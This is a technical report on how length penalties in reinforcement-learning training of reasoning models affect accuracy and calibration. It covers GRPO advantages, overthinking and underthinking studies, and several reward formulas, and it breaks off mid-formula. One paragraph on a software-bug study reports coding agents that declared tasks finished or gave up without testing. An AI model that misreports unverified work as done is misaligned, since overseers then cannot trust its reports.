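# Length Penalties in the Training of Reasoning Models: What a Charge on Thought Does to Accuracy and Calibration

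## Reasoning models and the cost of a token

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a competition problem, it sets up the algebra, tries a substitution, and often revisits earlier steps before giving an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of one, and a trace can run from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes the usual output as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marking the points where the model reconsiders.

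Many developers train reasoning models with a length penalty, which is any term or rule that reduces the training reward for longer attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two reasons for using one: to keep training stable and to curb overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer.

### One training step

The best-known reasoning model trained without a length penalty is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from a base model, one that has learned only to continue text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, a reward scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The main reward, for correctness, was 1 if an automatic check accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. A second, equally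 weighted reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. The company deliberately placed no constraint on the content or length of that reasoning.

In each training step, the model generates several complete attempts at each question in a batch, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and used 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 rollouts. The check scores every rollout. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the others in its group and adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more probable and those of worse-than-average rollouts less probable.

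The number that governs the size and direction of the adjustment is the advantage. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In words, it is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of four, with invented token counts and correctness as the only reward:

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
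|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2,000 | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4,000 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of plus and minus one. (The other common convention for the standard deviation divides by three here instead of four, which shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87.) Had three of the four been right, the mean would have been 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout would have scored +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The rarer outcome in a group gets the stronger correction. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

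Rollouts A and B receive the same reward. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use these same lengths to point out that a right answer receives the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50.

The method also gives a reward only at the end of each rollout. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formalize this in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, where every token before the last earns zero and the last earns the whole score. GRPO then applies the rollout's one advantage to all of its tokens. If rollout B solved the problem in its first 500 tokens and spent the other 1,500 repeating itself, the solution and the repetition are reinforced equally. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of training reasoning models, since one final reward has to supervise many tokens.

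### Why traces grow

During DeepSeek's run, the model's average score on the AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports the same pattern in a much smaller model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations while its performance more than tripled.

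The flat reward allows this but does not cause it, because rollouts A and B in the table earn the same reward. Researchers have found several possible causes.

The most innocent explanation for longer responses is that longer work solves harder problems. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 partway through training, both performance and length jumped. However, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that although harder questions do take more thinking, correct attempts at the same question tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. A long trace is therefore partly a sign of a hard question and partly of an attempt that is going wrong.

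The choice of training questions can also encourage longer responses. A question gives no signal when the sampled responses to it are all right or all wrong, so developers commonly drop easy questions to save computation. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that the model then learns mostly from problems that need long solutions and comes to associate length with reward. They kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight when training Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. With no length penalty in the reward, the model matched its baseline accuracy on AIME 2025 with solutions nearly half as long. The result fits their argument but doesn't quite isolate the effect of the easier problems, because they also capped responses at 16,000 tokens. The cap itself encourages shorter responses, and more than 15% of responses reached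 it early in training.

Habits learned on hard questions also spread to easy ones. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a set of questions that the model already answered correctly in every rollout at the start of training. By the formula above, those groups have an advantage of zero and should not affect length. The answers to them still got longer, on both training and test questions. Words of hesitation and checking, such as "however" and "wait", became more frequent on both easy and hard questions. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses the same weights for both, so training that makes it more likely to hesitate and check its work on an olympiad problem has the same effect on simple arithmetic. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the same drift in much larger models and call it "length inertia". When they doubled the response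 window of a 104-billion-parameter model from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average response nearly doubled in length, but its reward rose only marginally.

Finally, some of the growth may result from how GRPO accounts for length. GRPO as usually written divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. In the table, that gives every token of rollout C a push of −0.001, and every token of rollout D, which is four times as long, only −0.00025. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this rule penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. They removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B both ways. Responses lengthened in both runs while the reward was climbing, but under the standard rule they kept lengthening as the gains in reward slowed, and wrong answers ended up substantially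 longer.

Tang and colleagues found the reverse on their 104-billion-parameter model. Dividing by length kept response length flat, and weighting every token equally made responses grow. The two results may be compatible. Dividing by length also favours short correct answers (rollout A gets +0.02 per token and rollout B only +0.0005), so the net effect could depend on whether correct or incorrect rollouts dominate at a given stage of training, though this is a guess. On either result, the length of a model's reasoning depends on a normalising term unrelated to how much thought a question needs.

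Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it often shortens them, particularly early in training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained version of a 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 433 and 557 tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 466 for the starting model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes responses that shrank during training on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, perhaps because shorter ones were more likely to finish within the token limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced the reasoning trace to almost nothing, while a richer reward that also graded the reasoning made it grow sharply until the researchers added a length penalty. Responses tend to lengthen when a model starts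 out with short answers, trains on hard mathematics and has a token limit that leaves room for longer ones.

### Three kinds of cost

People mean at least three different things when they say that thinking is expensive for a model.

One cost of a token is the computing bill. A model generates its trace one token at a time, and each token takes processor time and memory and adds to the wait. The gains in accuracy shrink quickly as traces get longer. Tang and colleagues trained a one-trillion-parameter model to work at three levels of effort, which used on average 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens. Its accuracy on the AIME 2026 was 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4%. Going from the middle level to the top one took about two and a half times as many tokens and raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, though on a harder competition, the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament, the same step raised it by 4.3 points.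 Whoever runs the model pays this bill, which by itself has no effect on how the model reasons.

Another is a limit imposed while the model runs. The operator can set a token budget and force an answer when it runs out. Yue and colleagues describe subtler versions. One method detects words like "wait", inserts a prompt for the final answer at that point, and lets the model continue only if its confidence in the tentative answer is too low. Another blocks the words that tend to set off a new round of reflection. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the long traces return when the limit is lifted.

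The third is a length penalty in the training reward, which is the subject of this report. In one version that Lee and colleagues test, the reward drops by as much as 0.3 as the trace approaches the maximum length. Rollouts A and B would then no longer tie. The shorter one would have the higher advantage, so training would reinforce it more strongly, and some thousands of such comparisons would change the model itself. It would then write shorter traces even with no budget in force, including on questions that nobody had in mind when setting the penalty.

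A limit on response length acts as a length penalty when it is applied during training. *PAEC* (2026), which capped rollouts at 3,072 tokens to save computation, acknowledges that the cap selects against long reasoning, because a response cut off before its final answer cannot reliably earn the reward, however promising it was. Many models described as having no length penalty were therefore, strictly speaking, trained with a mild one.

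A length penalty in the reward also lowers the advantage of the whole rollout, so it applies to every token, whether that token is part of a useless repetition or a check that would have caught a mistake. Which of these the model stops producing depends on what happens to correlate with short, correct answers over many rollouts, not on the designer's choice.

### The question

This report examines how length penalties in training affect a model's accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of the model's attempts that end in a right answer. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

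The correctness reward directly measures only accuracy. A lucky guess and a sound derivation both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model was hesitant or certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists calibration alongside task success as a criterion for judging reasoning models, but the reward in the table has no term for calibration, and a length penalty does not add one.

A length penalty affects accuracy and calibration through the tokens it removes. If those tokens mostly restate or recheck work without changing the answer, accuracy should hold, and might even rise, since the longer attempts at a question are often the wrong ones. If they include the checks that catch errors, accuracy should fall, most of all on hard questions. In either case, calibration could change independently of accuracy. A model that has learned to stop early might give the same answers with the same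 confidence but less reasoning to support it, or it might lose only the repeated rechecking that made it doubt correct answers.

To measure how a length penalty affects accuracy and calibration, researchers need to train the same starting model with and without the penalty. Most of these comparisons use open models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter model above.

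## Overthinking and underthinking without a length penalty

Developers add a length penalty to remove reasoning that doesn't help, so its effect depends on how much of that reasoning there is. Most research on this question measures how released reasoning models use their tokens, without adding any pressure to be brief. Developers don't always publish the full training reward, so some of these models, perhaps including OpenAI's closed model o3, may already have been trained with a mild penalty.

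Researchers have found that reasoning models both overthink and underthink. Underthinking means abandoning a line of reasoning, or the whole attempt, too early.

### Wasted tokens

The standard example of overthinking comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), in which Chen, Xu and colleagues asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 solutions, all reaching the answer 5. The first solution took 39 tokens. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

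From such cases the researchers built a measure called outcome efficiency. For each of *N* questions, they divide the number of tokens up to the first correct answer (*c*) by the number in the whole response (*t*), and then take the average:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{t_1} + \frac{c_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{t_N}\right)$$

A response with no correct answer has an efficiency of zero. The response to 2 plus 3 has an efficiency of 39/901, or 4.3%. On elementary-school word problems, QwQ averaged 41.9% and DeepSeek-R1 45.9%. On MATH500, a set of 500 school competition problems, both averaged just above 50%. DeepSeek-R1 also repeated itself more on easier problems, writing an average of 4.6 solutions per problem in the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 in the two hardest.

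When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time, but the remaining cases matter. QwQ's accuracy on MATH500 was 93%, so if a later solution corrected the first in even 7% of its correct responses, the extra work added six or seven points of accuracy. The measure also depends on an answer key, and it counts a check that confirms a correct answer as waste even though the model had no key to show that the check was unnecessary.

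Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as starting when the expected gain from further thought falls below some threshold. They split the traces of four large open models into smaller steps and found two common patterns. In one, the model often reaches the correct answer early but keeps exploring alternatives. In the other, it converges on a single answer towards the end. They attribute most of the wasted thought to excessive checking and exploring.

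A cleaner way to measure wasted thinking is to run the same model with thinking switched on and off, which the Qwen3 family of open models allows. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *OptimalThinkingBench* as part of a test of 33 models. One of the 1,460 easy questions is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The hard questions are logic, graph and game puzzles and competition mathematics.

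| Model | Thinking | Accuracy, easy | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, hard | Total tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 95.9% | 0 | 14.0% | 2,223 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 47.7% | 13,858 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 96.9% | 0 | 18.9% | 1,501 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 55.5% | 12,057 |

Thinking raised accuracy by one or two points on the easy questions, where it took about 1,600 tokens, and roughly tripled accuracy on the hard ones. The gain for the 235-billion-parameter model is partly a result of how the researchers selected the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if a much smaller model with thinking on beat the 235-billion-parameter model with thinking off. Qwen3-8B was not used in that selection, and its gain is almost as large.

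The benchmark's score for easy questions combines accuracy with length. A correct answer after *k* thinking tokens scores 1 − *k*/1,000, or zero once *k* passes 1,000. This lowers Qwen3-235B's score from 98.3% to 14.6%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scores 83.3%, because it used only 154 thinking tokens on an average easy question. It also solved 57.9% of the hard questions, slightly more than Qwen3-235B. A model can therefore solve hard problems without deliberating at length over a unit conversion. o3 had the best combined score on the two halves, at 71.1%.

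Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of a single kind of task. They conclude that thinking is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range, since the model doesn't need it for trivial questions and fails very hard ones anyway. Their figures for date arithmetic are much stronger evidence of waste on easy questions than on hard ones. Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 3.5 points at the easiest of five levels, 20 points at the third, and 37 points at the fifth, where it went from 8.7% to 45.4%. The model still failed more than half of the hardest questions, but thinking helped more there than at any other level.

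### Answers found and then lost

All the overthinking described so far wastes tokens but doesn't change the answer. A model can also reach the correct answer, keep reasoning, and finish with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call the first kind verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking, and they measured the two separately.

They cut each trace at every line break, added a sentence to each opening portion stating that the model now had the answer, and made the model complete that answer immediately. This shows at which points the model could have answered correctly. A trace counts as harmful overthinking if the model could have answered correctly at some point but its final answer was wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which this happens.

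For Qwen3 the rate was 22.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33.3% on the AIME 2025. On the AIME the model finished with the correct answer 58.3% of the time. Had someone with the answer key stopped each trace at its first correct point, it would have scored 91.7%, after about 30 steps on average instead of 373. A second model, InternS1, had nearly the same harmful rates. (The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these percentages are coarse.)

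Most of the errors came from faulty logic or, on questions with images, from misreading the picture. Arithmetic mistakes were never the largest category. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decline if the gulls disappeared. It later changed its answer to herring, although it explained that the herring would increase.

These rates probably overstate the problem. The test counts a correct answer at any of several hundred points, and a model wavering between two options on a multiple-choice question will sometimes hold the correct one without a good reason to keep it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained the result, the harmful rate should be highest on multiple-choice questions. On their image questions, it was higher for free-form answers (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%). That is a fair point, but free-form questions may also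 be harder and produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to reach the correct answer briefly by luck.

With no thinking at all, Qwen3 scored 25% on the problems where the oracle scored 91.7%, so continuing to think gained far more answers than it lost. The oracle's score is therefore not by itself a reason to stop models sooner. The researchers also tried a stopping rule that needs no answer key, which ends the trace once the model's forced answer has stayed the same for several consecutive steps. Across their image benchmarks, waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two cut the trace to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

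They also report that the harmful rate rose under this rule, from 10.1% to 18.4% with five steps and 14.1% with two. A rule like this could well stop a model while its answer is temporarily wrong, but the figures are not quite consistent. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions that the model could have answered correctly at some point. Shortening a trace cannot increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% for full traces to 82.7% under the five-step rule. The drop in accuracy is therefore safer to rely on than the rise in the harmful rate.

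### Promising lines abandoned

Underthinking is harder to measure because it requires judging whether an abandoned idea would have worked. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided traces into thoughts, using words such as "alternatively" to find where the model changed its approach. They then gave two other reasoning models each thought and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model was fully confident that it could.

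Their underthinking score looks only at the *N* responses that ended in a wrong answer:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{f_1}{t_1} + \frac{f_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{f_N}{t_N}\right)$$

Here *f* is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought, and *t* is again the length of the whole response. If a response has no correct thought, *f* equals *t* and the response adds nothing to the score, since the model had no good idea to abandon.

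In the paper's worked example, QwQ-32B-Preview correctly recognised that two equations described ellipses. After 411 tokens it had got as far as setting the two expressions equal, which would have led to the answer. It then switched approaches repeatedly, going through 25 thoughts in all, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. Its underthinking score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. Underthinking in this sense means giving too few tokens to an idea that would have worked, however long the whole trace is.

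Across three hard test sets, the scores for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 37% to 65%, with no clear advantage for the stronger model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score on the AIME 2024, but that score averages only eight responses, because the model got just eight of the 30 problems wrong. It scored worse than QwQ on the other two sets.

Wang and colleagues also found at least one correct thought in over 70% of wrong responses, but errors by their judges inflate this figure. When tested on 55 thoughts known to be wrong, the judges accepted about 18% of them. If those errors were independent, the judges would accept at least one thought in about 70% of responses made up of six wrong thoughts. The errors are probably not independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but long wrong responses still give the judges many chances to err because they contain many thoughts. The judges also had the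 correct answer, so they could sometimes complete an idea that the original model could not have completed.

A model can also underthink by putting too little effort into a question as a whole. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, looked for this in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and R1-Preview, which is R1-Distill with further training. They sampled ten responses from each model to each mathematics question. They counted a question as easy for a model if all ten responses were right and hard if all ten were wrong.

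Among easy questions, the models wrote more when the question was harder. R1-Preview averaged 1,691 tokens on competition problems that both models found easy, and 2,833 on those that only it found easy. Among hard questions, this pattern was inconsistent. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on problems that only it failed, but 6,500 on problems that both failed, which were presumably harder. R1-Preview did the opposite on the same test set. Su and colleagues suggest that the models either fail to recognise the hardest problems or don't know enough to make a longer attempt. The limit of 8,000 tokens per response makes this comparison less reliable, since many attempts at hard problems must have reached it.

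Models that act as agents, running commands and editing files, can fail in a way that neither "overthinking" nor "underthinking" describes well. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models real software bugs to fix and studied nearly 4,000 of the resulting records. Some agents planned at length and did little. Others issued a string of dependent commands without checking whether the first had worked, or declared the task finished or gave up based on an untested prediction. A judge model without access to the outcomes scored each record from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a fix rate about eight percentage points lower.

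Cuadron and colleagues call all of this overthinking, but it isn't a matter of how many tokens a model uses. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly worse overthinking score at low reasoning effort than at high, 2.77 against 2.43. (The paper's text calls this a 35% difference, but it is about 14% by these figures.) An agent that quits without running the tests has arguably thought too little. A length penalty that shortened its reasoning would give it no particular reason to run them.

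### The selection problem

Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses on AIME 2024 used 225% more tokens than correct ones. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern on competition mathematics, where R1-Preview's wrong responses averaged 6,106 tokens and its correct ones 2,460. The extra thinking may not have caused the errors, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. The same pattern could appear even if every extra token helped the model.

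An invented example makes the point. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one, and thinking longer helps on both:

| Question | Short attempts correct | Long attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long attempts are more accurate than short ones on each question but much less accurate overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard question. This is the selection problem, and it can affect any comparison that pools different questions. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would shorten the model's reasoning and make it less accurate on both questions.

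Comparing several attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty. Su and colleagues did this by ranking the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest. Accuracy peaked at the shortest response in one of their four combinations of model and test set, at the second shortest in two, and at the fourth shortest in the other, then declined. This is better evidence that long attempts are worse, and it agrees with the earlier finding that correct attempts at a question tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. But it doesn't prove that length lowers accuracy. A model that makes an early mistake may write a longer response because it is trying to recover. The token limit also causes some of the decline, since a response that reaches 8,000 tokens without an answer is both very long and wrong.

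Caldarella and colleagues cut a single trace at different points, which also deals with the wrong-turn problem. The question and the reasoning up to the cut are the same, so any difference in the answer comes from what the model wrote afterwards or from chance in the forced answer. But a model doesn't normally have to answer halfway through a sentence of algebra, and an answer forced there may be worse than one it would have reached by planning for a short trace.

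Switching a model's thinking on and off also holds the question fixed, but it compares only two levels, a lot of thinking and supposedly none. The "off" setting doesn't entirely stop the thinking either, since Qwen3-8B still wrote over 2,000 tokens on each hard question with it off.

Researchers can also change the suspected behaviour and measure whether accuracy changes. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce a new thought, so that the model stayed longer with each idea, and they report that accuracy improved without retraining. This supports their claim that switching too early causes some errors, and it doesn't depend on their judges. Cuadron and colleagues had o1 attempt each bug twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which raised the share of bugs fixed from 21.0% to 27.3%. Both attempts used the same model and task, but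 the judge may simply have recognised signs of failure, such as an agent giving up. The corresponding experiment for length penalties is to train the same starting model with and without the penalty.

### Both faults in one model

The standard examples of overthinking and underthinking both come from QwQ-32B-Preview. When asked to add 2 and 3, it continued for 862 tokens after reaching the answer. On the ellipse problem, it abandoned a sound approach after 411 tokens and tried 24 others. In both cases the model kept switching approaches and seems to have been unable to judge reliably whether its existing answer or approach was right.

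Training on correctness alone does little to teach the model that sense on easy questions, because a group of rollouts that are all correct gives no training signal, even if one took 39 tokens and another 901. On hard questions, a fresh approach sometimes succeeds, so training can reinforce the habit of trying one. That habit may then spread to easy questions, like the drift in length that Wu and colleagues observed. However, nobody has traced either of QwQ's examples back to its training.

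Applying the same limit or the same proportional cut to every question can't fix both overthinking and underthinking. A limit of 1,000 tokens would leave the 901-token response to 2 plus 3 untouched. It would stop the ellipse attempt sooner, but only after the model had abandoned the good approach. Halving every trace would still leave over 400 wasted tokens on the sum, and it would cut off solutions to hard problems that needed their full length. The ellipse problem needed more tokens on the first approach and fewer on the rest.

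The most extreme uniform cut is to switch thinking off. For Qwen3-8B, this lowers accuracy by 2.2 points on Aggarwal and colleagues' easy questions and by 33.7 points on their hard ones. They also tried milder remedies, including changes to the training reward, prompts that discourage overthinking, and a router that decides when to switch thinking on. These often improved results on one half of the benchmark but worsened them on the other.

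Shortening some answers more than others looks more promising. Caldarella and colleagues compared two models that answer questions about images. DualMind-VLM had learned to choose whether to reason at all, while VL-Rethinker's training encouraged it to think. DualMind-VLM's traces were less than half as long (11.2 steps against 23.4), with almost the same accuracy (66.3% against 66.6%) and a somewhat lower harmful rate (8.6% against 11.1%). The models differ in other ways, so DualMind-VLM's training to be selective may not explain all of these differences. A length penalty in the reward can also shorten some answers more than others, even if it penalizes every token equally, because the model can learn to cut tokens where they matter least to its chance of being right.

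## How length penalties are written into the reward

Developers have written length penalties into the reward in at least eight ways. Some penalties compare a rollout's length with a fixed limit or a number in the prompt, and others compare it with the other rollouts in its group. For wrong answers, some ignore length, some penalize long answers, and one penalizes short answers most.

The table gives the reward for each rollout in an invented group of four on the same question, under correctness alone and under each of the eight penalties. Three rollouts reach the right answer, after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and one reaches a wrong answer after 2,000. The rest of the section explains the constants used.

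| Reward | 1,000 tokens, right | 3,000 tokens, right | 5,000 tokens, right | 2,000 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard cutoff at 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft limit from 4,000 to 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Exact target of 3,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Maximum of 3,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative to shortest and longest | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
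| Relative to the average right answer | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Scaled by success rate | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.625 | −0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.93 |

In the formulas below, *R* is the reward, *t* is the number of tokens in the rollout, and *C* is the correctness reward, which is either 1 or 0.

### Fixed limits

The simplest penalty is a hard cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, took three models that already reasoned at length, two with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, and trained them further with a token limit *L*:

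$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under a 4,000-token limit, the 5,000-token rollout gets no reward even though its answer is right. The researchers also stated the limit in the model's instructions, so the model didn't have to discover it by trial and error.

This leaves almost nothing to tune except *L*, but the reward drops from 1 to 0 at a single token. If a question needs more than *L* tokens, every rollout in the group earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it. One of the smaller models averaged 15,484 tokens on AIME 2024 before this training, so a sudden limit of 2,000 would presumably have cut off most of its attempts at problems that hard. Hou and colleagues therefore also tried lowering the limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. They started each round from the checkpoint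 with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

A soft limit replaces the sudden drop with a slope. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds this term to a correctness reward of +1 or −1:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le L - b \\ \dfrac{(L - b) - t}{b} & \text{if } L - b < t \le L \\ -1 & \text{if } t > L \end{cases}$$

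*b* is the width of the slope. For a 32-billion-parameter model, *L* was 20,480 tokens and *b* was 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384 tokens, and none of the four example rollouts would have reached it. The table uses smaller values, *L* = 6,000 and *b* = 2,000, so the 5,000-token rollout is halfway down the slope and loses 0.5.

*DAPO* argues that punishing every truncated rollout adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long, which may mislead the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Leaving truncated rollouts out of the training update raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. The soft penalty, added after one other change, raised it from 38% to 41%. Each technique was added on top of the earlier ones, so the gains might have been different in another order.

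Under this rule, a right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1, so length can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. But the soft limit is mainly a way to keep training stable, and like any fixed limit, it does little to reduce overthinking in responses that fit within it.

### A target in the prompt

A single limit for all questions also gives the user no say in how long the model thinks. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, appended an instruction to each training question asking the model to think for a certain number of tokens, *n*, which they drew at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward:

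$$R = C - \alpha\,|n - t|$$

They set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. With a target of 3,000, the 1,000-token and 5,000-token answers both miss by 2,000 and receive 0.4. The wrong answer misses by 1,000 and receives −0.3. Their training allowed only about 4,000 tokens, so the example's 5,000-token rollout could not have occurred there, but the arithmetic is the same.

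This version, L1-Exact, is the only one in the table that penalizes a right answer for being too short. That makes sense if the aim is to match the length the user requested, but on easy questions it teaches the model to pad its answers. The penalty can also outweigh correctness. A right answer that misses its target by more than about 3,333 tokens scores below zero, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores zero. Given the range of targets and the limit on length, this could happen only in extreme cases, such as a 4,000-token response to a request for 100 tokens.

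Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the model further to treat the number as a maximum:

$$R = C \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - t) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. The reward reaches 1 when the response is about 1,667 tokens under the limit, and 0 when it is about 1,667 tokens over. Under a limit of 3,000 tokens, the 1,000-token answer therefore already earns the full reward, and shortening it further does not raise the reward. If the limit is below 1,667 tokens, the reward never reaches 1, so any shortening raises it.

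In both versions, the user has to supply a number for how much thought a question needs, usually before knowing how hard the question is.

### Comparison within the group

The rollouts in a group already give a rough idea of how long an answer needs to be, so a penalty can compare them with one another. Kimi k1.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, was an early large model whose developers published a penalty of this kind. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a length reward based on the shortest and longest rollouts in the group, which the team added to slow the growth of responses during training:

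$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}$$

$$R = C + w \times \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(0, \lambda) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weight *w* sets how strongly length affects the reward. In the example, the shortest rollout has 1,000 tokens and the longest 5,000, so λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for the three right answers. With a weight of 1, their rewards are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The wrong answer has a λ of 0.25, but the rule replaces positive values with zero for wrong answers, so it gets no bonus for being short. At 4,000 tokens, it would score −0.25. Every right answer in a group scores higher than every wrong one as long as the weight is below 2.

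Preliminary experiments suggested that the penalty could slow down early training, so the team trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. *Kimi k1.5* calls this a gradual warm-up, but as described it is a switch from off to on. To make a shorter-thinking version, the team later picked the checkpoint with the best balance of performance and length and trained it in a separate phase with the same penalty and a much lower maximum length, which in effect added a hard cutoff.

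The penalty depends only on where a rollout's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group, not on how far apart those two are. If a group contained only two right answers, of 400 and 410 tokens, they would earn 1.5 and 0.5, the same as answers of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. One extreme rollout can also change the penalty for all the others. If the wrong answer in the example had run to 20,000 tokens, the right answers would have earned 1.50, 1.39 and 1.29, and most of the pressure to shorten the 5,000-token answer would have disappeared.

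Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid that second problem by measuring length only against the right answers. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using the reward

$$R = C\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{t - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

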